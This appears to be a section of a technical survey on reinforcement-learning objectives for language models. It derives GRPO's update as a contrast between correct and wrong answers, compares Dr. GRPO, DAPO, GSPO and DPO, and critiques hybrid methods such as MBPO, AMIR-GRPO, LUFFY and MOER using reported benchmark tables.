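$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i g_i = \frac{1}{G}\left[ k\,\frac{G-k}{Gs}\,\bar g_+ - (G-k)\,\frac{k}{Gs}\,\bar g_- \right] = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2 s}\left(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\right) = s\left(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\right),$$

because $k(G-k)/G^2$ is $s^2$. The update moves the policy away from its average wrong answer and towards its average correct one, and $s$ scales the move. With the division by length, the same formula holds if $g_i$ is the gradient averaged over the answer's tokens.

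Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, derived a version of this identity that includes clipping, and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrote it as a contrast over all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what it implies for groups of realistic size. For eight answers, the values are:

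| Correct answers | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong | Multiplier $s$ | $s^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A lone correct answer gets the largest advantage in the table, but the multiplier for the whole question, $s$, is largest when the group splits evenly between correct and wrong answers. Bay and Yearick call $s$ the size of the update. That is exactly right in their one-parameter example, where $\bar g_+ - \bar g_-$ is always 1. In a language model, this difference also depends on how much the correct and wrong answers have in common, so two questions with the same $s$ can change the weights by very different amounts.

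### Silent groups and the choice of questions

If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing. For a model that answers correctly with probability $p$, the chance of such a silent group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Chance of a correct answer | $G=2$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
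| 70% or 30% | 58% | 5.8% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 90% or 10% | 82% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 95% or 5% | 90.5% | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 99% or 1% | 98% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, 44% of its groups of sixteen thus give no signal. Real data sets contain many questions that often give no signal. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 attempts at each problem. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal on average; with groups of 64, 17% still would. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula describes these data well.

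They also say that no group size would help with 11.2% of the problems, because the model solved them either never or every time. This claim is too strong, because a model with a 1% chance of success fails 64 times in a row more than half the time. With enough attempts, the model would eventually solve some of the problems it never solved, though few developers would use that much compute.

Mixed groups on hard questions also carry less signal. Bay and Yearick compared the average multiplier, counting silent groups as zero, with its value for very large groups. Reaching 95% of that value takes 11 answers at a 50% success rate and 69 at a 5% success rate, where eight answers reach only 54%. A fixed group size therefore produces too many answers for some questions and too few for others. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates this with one question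 that the model first solved on its second attempt and another on its tenth. With eight attempts each, the easier question gets more than it needs and the harder one contributes nothing.

Developers therefore have to match the questions to the model. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked before training how often their base models solved a problem at least once in eight attempts. One check at the start isn't enough, because success rates rise during training. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 questions with starting difficulties drawn from Big-Math, and the share of questions that gave no learning signal climbed towards 100% as the policies mastered them. Their policies had one parameter per question, so progress on one question could not help with another, whereas in a language model it can.

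On multiple-choice and yes/no questions, a model can produce a mix of right and wrong answers by guessing. A model that guesses blindly among four options is right 25% of the time, and only 10% of its groups of eight answers are all right or all wrong and therefore provide no learning signal. Blind guessing on yes/no questions produces nearly the largest possible multiplier. The verifier then rewards whatever reasoning preceded a lucky guess. Over many groups, the accidental updates to the reasoning cancel out. The remaining update makes the correct answer more likely for that one question, which the model can achieve by memorizing the answer. GRPO needs mixed groups to learn, but a mixed group doesn't show that the question is a good one.

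### What Dr. GRPO, DAPO and GSPO change

*Dr. GRPO* ("GRPO done right"), the method of Liu, Chen and colleagues, removes the objective's divisions by answer length and by standard deviation.

The division by length spreads an answer's advantage over its tokens, so long wrong answers are penalized less per token than short ones. With an advantage of −0.58, each token of a 100-token wrong answer gets −0.0058, while each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer gets −0.00058. Among correct answers, short ones get the stronger push per token. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this bias may explain part of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers throughout training, which many researchers took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. They also found the same division in several popular implementations of PPO, although PPO's objective doesn't contain it.

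They report that Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer without hurting reasoning performance. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the two divisions because the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was already strong. Even before reinforcement learning, the Qwen models scored about 60% higher with no prompt template than with the usual worked examples in the prompt.

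*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation of length with results from a simpler fine-tuning method, in which training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) acknowledges the mechanism but argues that its effect on GRPO is minor, because the contributions of correct and incorrect answers roughly balance within a step.

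Dropping the division by length seems to change accuracy little. In one comparison in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), GRPO solved 76.5% of problems on the first attempt and Dr. GRPO 77.2%, and with 256 attempts both solved 95.0%. On a harder set, the first-attempt scores were 10.3% and 11.0%. Dr. GRPO had a clearer lead in another comparison, with 83.4% to GRPO's 79.2% when averaged over different numbers of attempts. The main reason to drop the division is that it shortens wrong answers, so training and use take less compute.

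Dr. GRPO removes the division by standard deviation, which changes the multiplier from $s$ to $s^2$. A group of eight with one correct answer then counts for 44% as much as an evenly split group, compared with 66% under GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues call GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a *difficulty bias*. In the limit of large groups, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate $p$, while GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so an extra percentage point of success counts 2.3 times as much at a 5% success rate as at 50%.

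This bias is easy to exaggerate. GRPO's multiplier is still smaller for easy questions than for evenly split ones, so the division alone can't make easy questions dominate the updates unless they are very numerous. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, nonetheless recommends Dr. GRPO when the easiest prompts seem to dominate. Bay and Yearick calculate that, with very large groups, Big-Math questions with success rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 24.7% of the total signal under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In their simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

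The extra weight can also help. In the same simulation, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the questions to 99%, while Dr. GRPO reached 88%. Some of this gap may come from step size, since $s^2$ is never more than half of $s$.

*DAPO* (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization) keeps the division by standard deviation and makes four other changes, which *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) sets out with the reason for each:

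- It raises the upper clipping limit. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 per batch, whereas a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. A higher limit, such as 1.28, gives rare tokens somewhat more room and so encourages exploration.
- It adds up the loss over all tokens in the group and divides by their total number, so a token counts equally in a long answer and a short one.
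- It lowers the reward of overlong answers. Rewards are then no longer strictly binary, and the identity above holds only approximately.
- It discards silent groups and samples other questions until the batch is full, a procedure called dynamic sampling. Silent groups have no gradient of their own, but they shrink the average over the batch and leave it noisier.

The objective in *DAPO* (2025) also has no KL term. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out a drawback of dynamic sampling, which is that it requires extra answers. In the simulation by Bay and Yearick, it required 3.5 times as many. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), common training packages have adopted token averaging in their standard GRPO loss, so two papers that both report results for "GRPO" may have used different objectives.

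*GSPO* (group sequence policy optimization) replaces GRPO's separate token probability ratios with one ratio for the entire answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. The verifier scores a whole answer, but GRPO corrects and clips each token separately, and the noise in these corrections accumulates over a long answer. If four tokens have ratios of 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, GSPO assigns 1.02 to all of them. It also clips the answer as a whole, so either every token contributes to the update or none does. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* reports that this removes far more tokens from the update than GRPO's clipping does. It also finds that GSPO keeps GRPO's division by length and is harmed more by it than GRPO is.

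### In what sense the advantage is biased

The group's mean reward is only an estimate of the model's true success rate. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that this estimate is biased in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, which are the only groups that produce an update.

Suppose the true success rate is 5% and the group has eight answers. A mixed group contains at least one correct answer, so its mean is at least 12.5%, and on average it is 14.9%, nearly three times the true rate. Before the division by standard deviation, a correct answer should get an advantage of 0.95 but gets 0.83 on average, and a wrong one should get −0.05 but gets −0.145. On easy questions the errors are reversed, and wrong answers get too small a penalty.

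The paper's title overstates this result. As Yang and colleagues state, the group mean is an unbiased estimate over all groups, including silent ones, where every advantage is zero. The excessive penalties for wrong answers in mixed groups offset those zeros. Averaged over all groups of eight, correct and wrong answers each get exactly seven eighths of their proper advantage at any difficulty, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for the difference. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, introduces an error that depends on difficulty, which is why groups of eight reach only 54% of the large-group signal at a 5% success rate.

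Yang and colleagues also tested a correction. It tracks the model's recent average accuracy, gives more weight to correct answers on questions harder than that average and to wrong answers on easier ones, and gives less weight to the rest. The average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, were:

| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
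| GRPO | 46.5 | 49.6 | 25.7 |
| GRPO, corrected | 48.7 | 52.5 | 27.1 |
| GSPO | 47.1 | 50.2 | 24.9 |
| GSPO, corrected | 49.2 | 51.7 | 25.8 |
| DAPO | 46.8 | 50.7 | 26.5 |
| DAPO, corrected | 49.5 | 53.4 | 28.1 |

The correction improved scores in all nine cases, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. It gives extra weight to rare successes, which could help even if every advantage were exact, so these gains don't establish that bias was the problem. Without the correction, the three algorithms finished within 1.6 points of one another on every model, so the choice of algorithm mattered less than adding the correction.

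### How close GRPO is to DPO

A mixed group of two is a preference pair in which the verifier has chosen the winner. Its standard deviation is 0.5, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the GRPO update is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(g_+ - g_-\right).$$

For the same two answers, a DPO step is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left(g_+ - g_-\right),$$

where $m$ is the DPO margin and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Both steps point in the same direction and differ only in a positive factor.

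*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) states as a general theorem that, with binary rewards and no clipping, the gradients of GRPO and DPO are equal up to positive weights. The comparison also has to leave out GRPO's KL term and treat answer length the same way in both methods. In a group of $G$ answers, $k$ of them correct, GRPO gives every pair of a correct and a wrong answer the same weight, $1/(G\sqrt{k(G-k)})$. With two correct answers out of eight, each of the twelve pairs has a weight of 0.036. DPO would give each of those pairs a weight that depends on its margin. Because the weights differ, the summed gradients can point in different directions, so the theorem doesn't imply that both methods make the same update for groups of more than two.

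Three differences between GRPO and DPO remain even where the theorem applies. The first is which model wrote the answers. GRPO usually trains on answers from the current policy or a very recent version of it, while ordinary DPO trains on stored pairs that may come from any model. This difference comes from how the methods are usually used, not from their losses, since DPO can also run online and developers can put stored pairs into a GRPO loss.

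DPO needs the reference model to compute the margin, which determines the weight of every pair. GRPO uses it only in the KL penalty, so GRPO without that penalty needs no reference model.

The most important difference between DPO and GRPO is when their updates shrink. DPO gives a pair less weight once the policy ranks it correctly, even if the model still gives other kinds of wrong answers. GRPO gives the answers in any mixed pair the full advantages of +1 and −1, however well the policy already ranks them. Its updates shrink only because mixed pairs become rarer as the model improves. At a 50% success rate, half of all pairs are mixed, and at 95%, fewer than a tenth are. Clipping limits how much one batch can change a token's probability, but the ratios start again at 1 in the next batch.

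A GRPO step could lower the probability of correct answers, as a DPO step can, because subtracting $g_-$ from $g_+$ cancels whatever the correct and wrong answers share. But GRPO samples fresh answers, so the next group would contain fewer correct ones, and the verifier would score the answers that replaced them. Offline DPO samples no new answers during training, so those replacements are never scored.

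### Two answers instead of sixteen

GRPO may not need large groups if it works by contrasting answers. Large groups are usually justified because they estimate the average reward more accurately, but Wu and colleagues argue that the contrast matters because it reduces noise in the update. A correct and a wrong answer to the same question come from the same model and tend to share much of their random variation, so subtracting one gradient from the other removes the shared part. If the two gradients have correlation $\rho$, the best possible weighting leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance, or 36% for a correlation of 0.8. But GRPO weights both sides equally, so if the gradients have the same variance, subtraction reduces noise only when the correlation is above 0.5. Wu and colleagues expect a substantial correlation but report no measurement of it.

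They tested the idea by training three models on mathematics problems with groups of 2 and of 16. All the runs went through about 7,500 questions ten times. The smaller groups used 0.15 million answers in place of 1.2 million, or 12.5% as many, and took 21% of the training time. By their calculation, these models kept 98.1% of the performance. Averaging their single-attempt accuracies over the five test sets gives:

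| Model and training questions | Untrained | 2 answers | 16 answers | Hours, 2 vs 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 vs 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 vs 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 vs 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO subset | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 vs 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO subset | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 vs 17.7 |

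The 98.1% includes ability that the models had before training. With an eighth of the answers, groups of two improved on the untrained model by about 94% as much as groups of sixteen did, and by 85% as much for the DeepSeek model. Judging by the training curves, groups of two also worked well on geometry questions with diagrams and on programming tasks.

The comparison changed more than the group size. To keep 512 answers in each batch, Wu and colleagues used 256 questions per batch with groups of two and 32 with groups of sixteen. They also multiplied the learning rate by eight for groups of two, to compensate for fewer updates. The objective also changed, because every mixed pair has the same standard deviation. Dividing by it only doubles the update, so two-answer GRPO favors the same questions as Dr. GRPO. In a separate test without that division, groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 all improved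 along similar curves, which is better evidence that group size itself matters little.

The main worry about training with pairs is hard questions. Wu and colleagues argue that eight visits to a question with two attempts each offer at least as good a chance of finding a correct answer as one visit with sixteen, provided that the model improves between visits. This is right when the total number of attempts is equal, but their main experiment gave each question 20 attempts with pairs and 160 with groups of sixteen. If a model's success rate on a question stayed at 5%, it would have a 36% chance of finding no correct answer in 20 attempts, and a 0.03% chance in 160. The DeepSeek model's results are consistent with this. With 32 tries per problem, it solved 46.8% of the 2025 AIME after training with pairs and 56.4% after training with groups of sixteen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on MATH showed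 the opposite, with 38.9% after pairs and 34.2% after groups of sixteen, so a test this small can't show whether pairs are worse for hard questions.

For any question, on average at least half of two-answer groups give no training signal, because both answers are right or both are wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried replacing these pairs with new samples, as DAPO does. In a longer run on MATH, this version reached higher test scores in less time than training with groups of sixteen.

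## Putting stored pairs and fresh answers into one objective

In GRPO, a group of two sampled answers, one correct and one incorrect, works as a preference pair. Conversely, Liu and colleagues treat each stored pair as a group of two in their method, Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization (MBPO). They train on these pairs with the GRPO loss, in the same batches as the groups sampled for closed-ended questions. Other researchers add a preference loss to GRPO, put a stronger model's answers into the group, or rewrite preference pairs as questions. The designs differ mainly in how strongly the stored data influences the policy.

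### The two kinds of data in MBPO

MBPO is meant to make a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, rely less on habits learned from text. Liu and colleagues measure how much an answer depends on the picture by its *image information gain*,

$$\mathrm{IIG} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, I) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, I_{\text{blank}}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $I$ the image, and $I_{\text{blank}}$ an image of the same size with every pixel at zero. If the model gives an answer probability 0.6 with the image and 0.15 with the blank one, the gain is ln 4, or 1.39. If both probabilities are 0.6, the gain is zero, because the model would have given that answer blind.

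The chosen answers came from 60,000 open-ended examples drawn from MMSeed-163K, a public set of instructions about images. The reference answers were scored with a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, and the 10,000 with the highest gain were kept. The gain is summed over an answer's tokens, so the selection probably favors long answers, where many slightly informative words can add up to a high score.

For the rejected answers, the model receives an altered image. The alteration procedure moves each pixel by 4/255 of its range in whichever direction would make the chosen answer less likely. It repeats this 20 times, keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

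In one example, the chosen answer describes a dog with its head out of a car window. Given the altered image, Qwen2-VL-7B described a dog in a stroller on a residential street. Given an image with random noise added instead, it still described a dog in a car, looking outside. That answer is correct, so using it as the rejected answer would train the model to avoid a true statement.

The online part uses all of the roughly 2,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions in MMSeed, with sixteen sampled answers to each. On a question about which tennis shot a woman was hitting, Qwen2-VL-7B chose the right letter in seven of sixteen attempts, and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in thirteen.

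### How hard a stored pair pulls

Each batch contains $B$ examples, drawn at random from the stored pairs and the questions together. MBPO maximizes

$$\frac{1}{B}\left( \sum_{\text{pairs}} \frac{L_w + L_l}{2} \;+\; \sum_{\text{questions}} \frac{L_1 + \dots + L_G}{G} \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \right).$$

Here $L_w$ and $L_l$ are the terms for the chosen and rejected answers in a stored pair, and $L_1, \dots, L_G$ are the terms for the sampled answers to a question. Each $L$ is the clipped term from GRPO's objective, with one ratio for the whole answer. This ratio is the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy at the start of the batch. The chosen answer gets a reward of 2 and the rejected answer gets 0.

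Liu and colleagues don't analyze this loss any further. What follows is a derivation from their formula, not a result they report.

The two rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. At the first update, the pair contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(g_w - g_l\right),$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The multiplier for a sampled group is $s$, which reaches ½ only when the group splits evenly. The tennis question has a multiplier of 0.496 for the older model and 0.39 for the newer one, and a silent group has zero. A stored pair therefore always pulls with the greatest weight a sampled group can have. (Some programs compute the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator. The pair's advantages are then ±0.71 and its multiplier is 0.35, while sixteen evenly split answers get 0.48.)

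GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards, so a developer can't scale the rewards to give some pairs more weight than others or to weight pairs relative to questions.

DPO gives the same pair a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.05 at the start and 0.005 once the margin $m$ has grown to 3. MBPO's weight is 0.5 at the start of every batch, however well the policy already separates the two answers. A lower learning rate can offset the tenfold difference at the start, but it can't make MBPO's weight shrink from batch to batch as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate when they removed the shrinking weight from DPO.

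The KL penalty may stop a rejected answer's probability from falling further, if the training code also computes the penalty on stored answers. The penalty's derivative with respect to an answer's log-ratio $\rho$ is then $\beta(1 - e^{-\rho})$. For a rejected answer, the penalty balances the downward pull of 1 when $\beta(e^{-\rho} - 1) = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this happens at $\rho = -2.4$, where the answer has one eleventh of its probability under the reference model. For a chosen answer, the penalty's downward pull never exceeds 0.1, which is too weak to stop the upward pull of 1. This calculation ignores how updates on each answer affect the other.

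The loss doesn't correct for who wrote the answers. A proper correction would divide the policy's probability of each answer by the writer's probability of it. The writer of a chosen answer is whoever wrote the reference text, and the writer of a rejected answer is the model looking at a different image. MBPO instead divides by the probability under a recent version of the policy, so the ratio starts at 1 for every answer, even those the policy would almost never give. Clipping never takes effect if there is only one update per batch, and Liu and colleagues don't state the number of updates in the main text or appendix.

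Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only on answers from the current policy, not on stored ones, because they knew of no proof that its correction for answers from other policies works when the advantage is assigned to a whole answer. They point out that DPO doesn't depend on how the answers were generated. One could therefore add a DPO loss on the stored pairs to a GRPO loss on the questions. Liu and colleagues don't compare MBPO with this alternative. Their model did not degenerate, but they trained it for only about three hours on four GPUs, with a low learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. One pass through 12,000 examples in batches of sixteen takes only 750 updates.

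### What the combination gained

Liu and colleagues trained two models on the pairs alone, on the questions alone, and on both. The sentence-level CHAIR rate is the share of image descriptions that mention at least one object not in the image, and the object-level rate is the share of mentioned objects that aren't there. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Pairs only | Online only | Both |
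|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR, sentence level (lower is better) | 14.1 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| CHAIR, object level (lower is better) | 6.9 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| MMHal-Bench, score | 3.68 | 3.56 | 3.83 | 3.75 |
| MM-Vet | 62.2 | 61.3 | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| MMStar | 62.0 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| MME, cognition | 643.5 | 650.7 | 643.6 | 653.6 |
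| MME, perception | 1680.1 | 1693.5 | 1680.0 | 1690.8 |
| MMBench | 83.2 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| AI2D | 82.6 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 82.5 |

Combining stored pairs with online training gave the lowest hallucination rates, but either alone gave most of the reduction. The sentence-level rate fell to 6.4% with the combination, and would have fallen to 2.5% if the two separate reductions had added up. The combination scored lower than online training alone on the MMHal-Bench score, MMBench and AI2D, and lower than pairs alone on the perception part of MME. On MMBench and AI2D, it also scored 0.1 points below the untrained model.

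It is surprising that training on questions that need only a letter or a "yes" or "no" improved long descriptions so much. The model may have learned to attend more closely to the image, or its descriptions may have become shorter, with fewer chances to name an object that isn't there. Liu and colleagues don't report the length of the descriptions.

The results depended heavily on how the pairs were made. When random noise replaced the targeted alterations, training on pairs alone lowered the sentence-level rate only to 12.4%. On the older Qwen2-VL-7B, the standard pairs gave a CHAIR rate of 7.8%, and combining them with the online questions gave 7.5%. Pairs from images altered in 5 steps instead of 20 gave 4.5% without any online training. That change reduced the CHAIR rate about ten times as much as adding the online questions did, but the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was higher (0.40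 against 0.33).

They report no repeated runs or error bars, so it is hard to tell which smaller differences are real. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, so the gap between 0.36 and 0.33 amounts to three questions. The combination also trained on 12,000 examples, compared with 10,000 or 2,000 for its parts, and there was no run on 12,000 pairs. The evidence that using both kinds of data together reduces hallucination is fair for the newer model and weak for the older one. It doesn't show that this loss is a particularly good way to combine them.

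Online training can also make hallucination worse. In *Skywork R1V2*, Chris, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model for long reasoning and observed that too strong a reinforcement signal can induce visual hallucinations. They believe stronger visual reasoning requires more "creative interpolation" between the elements of an image. Their recipe is also a hybrid, but in separate stages. It starts with mixed preference optimization, which adds two terms to a DPO loss. One trains the policy to score single answers as good or bad, and the other is an SFT term on the chosen answer. GRPO follows, with a reward that sums a rule-based check, a format check and a reward model's score.

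The two findings are compatible. Liu and colleagues trained briefly on simple questions about what an image shows, whereas Chris and colleagues trained for competition problems that need long chains of reasoning, during which a model can come to rely less on the image. Skywork R1V2 also ran short of useful groups. The share of samples with a nonzero advantage fell from about 60% at the start of GRPO to under 40% later, so the researchers replayed earlier samples.

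### A preference loss on GRPO's own answers

A developer can add a preference loss to GRPO without any stored pairs, because every mixed group already contains better and worse answers. *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) pairs answers from the same group whenever their rewards differ by more than a threshold, computes a DPO loss on all these pairs, and adds it to the GRPO loss with a coefficient $\lambda$. It divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length so that long answers don't dominate. During training, $\lambda$ rises when the preference term contributes too little to the total loss and falls when it contributes too much.

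Their reason is that a group of $G$ answers contains up to $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons, while GRPO reduces them to $G$ advantages. But the comparisons come from the rewards and contain no information that the rewards lack. GRPO's update is in fact already a sum over all pairs:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i g_i = \frac{1}{G^2\,\mathrm{std}} \sum_{i<j} (r_i - r_j)(g_i - g_j).$$

GRPO weights each pair by the difference in reward. The preference term gives every pair above the threshold the same initial weight, which shrinks as the margin grows.

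This matters when rewards have more than two values. Yari and Koto gave 2 points for a correct answer, up to 0.9 for its format, and up to 1 for calibration, which required the model to state how confident it was. A well-formatted correct answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns 3.89 points. A wrong answer earns 1.09 with the same confidence and 1.86 with a confidence of 0.2. The correct answer is therefore 2.80 points above the confident wrong one, while the two wrong answers are 0.77 apart. GRPO gives the pair with the larger gap 3.6 times as much weight. The preference term starts both pairs at the same weight, so it puts relatively more weight on ranking the wrong answers.

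They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with groups of eight. The accuracies with one attempt, in percent, include:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO → AMIR-GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO → AMIR-GRPO | Gemma-3-4B, GRPO → AMIR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.6 → 83.4 | 90.4 → 90.2 | 86.2 → 86.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 → 32.8 | 45.0 → 47.8 | 29.4 → 35.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 26.4 → 27.0 | 36.2 → 36.4 | 22.2 → 22.7 |
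| LiveMathBench | 19.0 → 23.1 | 27.4 → 30.2 | 13.9 → 15.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.8 → 2.1 | 4.2 → 5.8 | 3.7 → 5.8 |

The preference term helped on every test set except the one the models had trained for, where it made almost no difference. Some of these gains are tiny in absolute terms. On the 2025 AIME, which has 30 problems, the models made eight attempts at each, and the three improvements were three, four and five more correct answers out of 240. The best strength for the preference term also varied between models and test sets, so the method has one more setting to tune than GRPO does.

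Lanchantin and colleagues tried nearly the same thing and found nothing. They paired each correct answer with each incorrect one, averaged the DPO losses, and added a GRPO loss on the same answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GroupDPO}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}.$$

On mathematics problems, the reward and the entropy (a measure of how varied the answers are) were about the same as with DPO alone. Using all the pairs was also no better than picking one at random.

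The algebra predicts this null result for binary rewards. Both losses push up the probability of the same correct answers and push down that of the same wrong ones, so adding them mostly changes the size of the step. The gains of Yari and Koto may come from their graded rewards, which distinguish among wrong answers. They may also come from the choice of baseline, since Yari and Koto compared their sum with GRPO, and Lanchantin and colleagues compared theirs with DPO. No experiment separates these explanations. In MBPO, by contrast, the two parts of the loss are computed on different answers to different questions, and the stored pairs add information that the verifier doesn't provide.

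### Expert answers inside the group

GRPO can also use single stored answers instead of pairs. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LUFFY, a method in which each group contains seven answers from the policy and one correct solution from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The policy's own incorrect answers serve as the rejected ones.

In LUFFY, the expert's solution has less influence the more often the policy succeeds. LUFFY doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so an advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. If all seven of the policy's answers are wrong, the mean is 1/8, the expert's solution gets +0.875, and each of the others gets −0.125. If four are right, every correct answer, including the expert's, gets +0.375. If all seven are right, every advantage is zero. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time, all seven of its answers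 will be wrong in about 70% of groups. Under ordinary GRPO, these groups would provide no training signal, but in LUFFY they are where the expert's solution has the most influence.

The probability ratio includes the expert's own probability of each token. Yan and colleagues set this to 1, which lets them use existing solutions without running the expert again. The ratio, which weights the token's gradient, then equals the policy's probability of the token. A token to which the policy gives probability 0.9 gets ninety times the weight of one at 0.01. Training therefore mostly reinforces the steps the policy would have written anyway and has little effect on the unfamiliar ones, which are the reason for using an expert's solution. Yan and colleagues saw the variety of the policy's answers collapse much faster than in ordinary GRPO.

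They fixed this by replacing the ratio $u$ with $u/(u + 0.1)$. A later method, by Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MOER*, divides the token's probability by its own current value or by 0.1, whichever is larger. Working out the derivatives gives these weights on a token's log-probability gradient, before multiplication by the advantage:

| Token's probability under the policy | SFT, or a chosen answer in MBPO | Expert's probability set to 1 | LUFFY | MOER |
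|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 |

LUFFY gives the most weight to tokens that have a low but not negligible probability under the policy. MOER treats most tokens as SFT would and reduces the weight only on very improbable ones. Zhong and colleagues describe all such losses as softened forms of SFT, and the table supports that description. MBPO, by contrast, applies full weight to every token of a chosen answer, however improbable the token is under the policy.

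MOER also gives the policy the beginning of the expert's reasoning and lets it write the rest. The policy gets all of the reasoning at first, and after 50 steps the share gradually shrinks to a tenth. If the completed answer is wrong, MOER replaces it with the expert's full solution. Without this replacement, the average on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.1 to 46.2 and training eventually collapsed.

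Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ten methods on the same 46,000 or so problems. Some of the average scores, in percent, were:

| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| SFT on expert solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| GRPO | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| GRPO with an added SFT loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 48.4 | 57.3 |
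| TRAPO | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| MOER | 49.1 | 59.0 |

GRPO with an added SFT loss did worse on mathematics than either SFT or GRPO alone, even though it used the same expert solutions and verifier as LUFFY. Combining two losses that work well separately can therefore make results worse, and the weight on each expert token seems to matter a great deal.

LUFFY's advantage is also smaller in this comparison. Yan and colleagues reported that LUFFY beat earlier methods of training with a verifier by 6.4 points on mathematics and 6.2 points on tasks outside mathematics. On equal data, LUFFY led GRPO by 2.9 points on mathematics and had no lead on the general benchmarks. Its benefit may be clearer for weak models. Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on hard problems with LUFFY, while GRPO worked only on an easier set.

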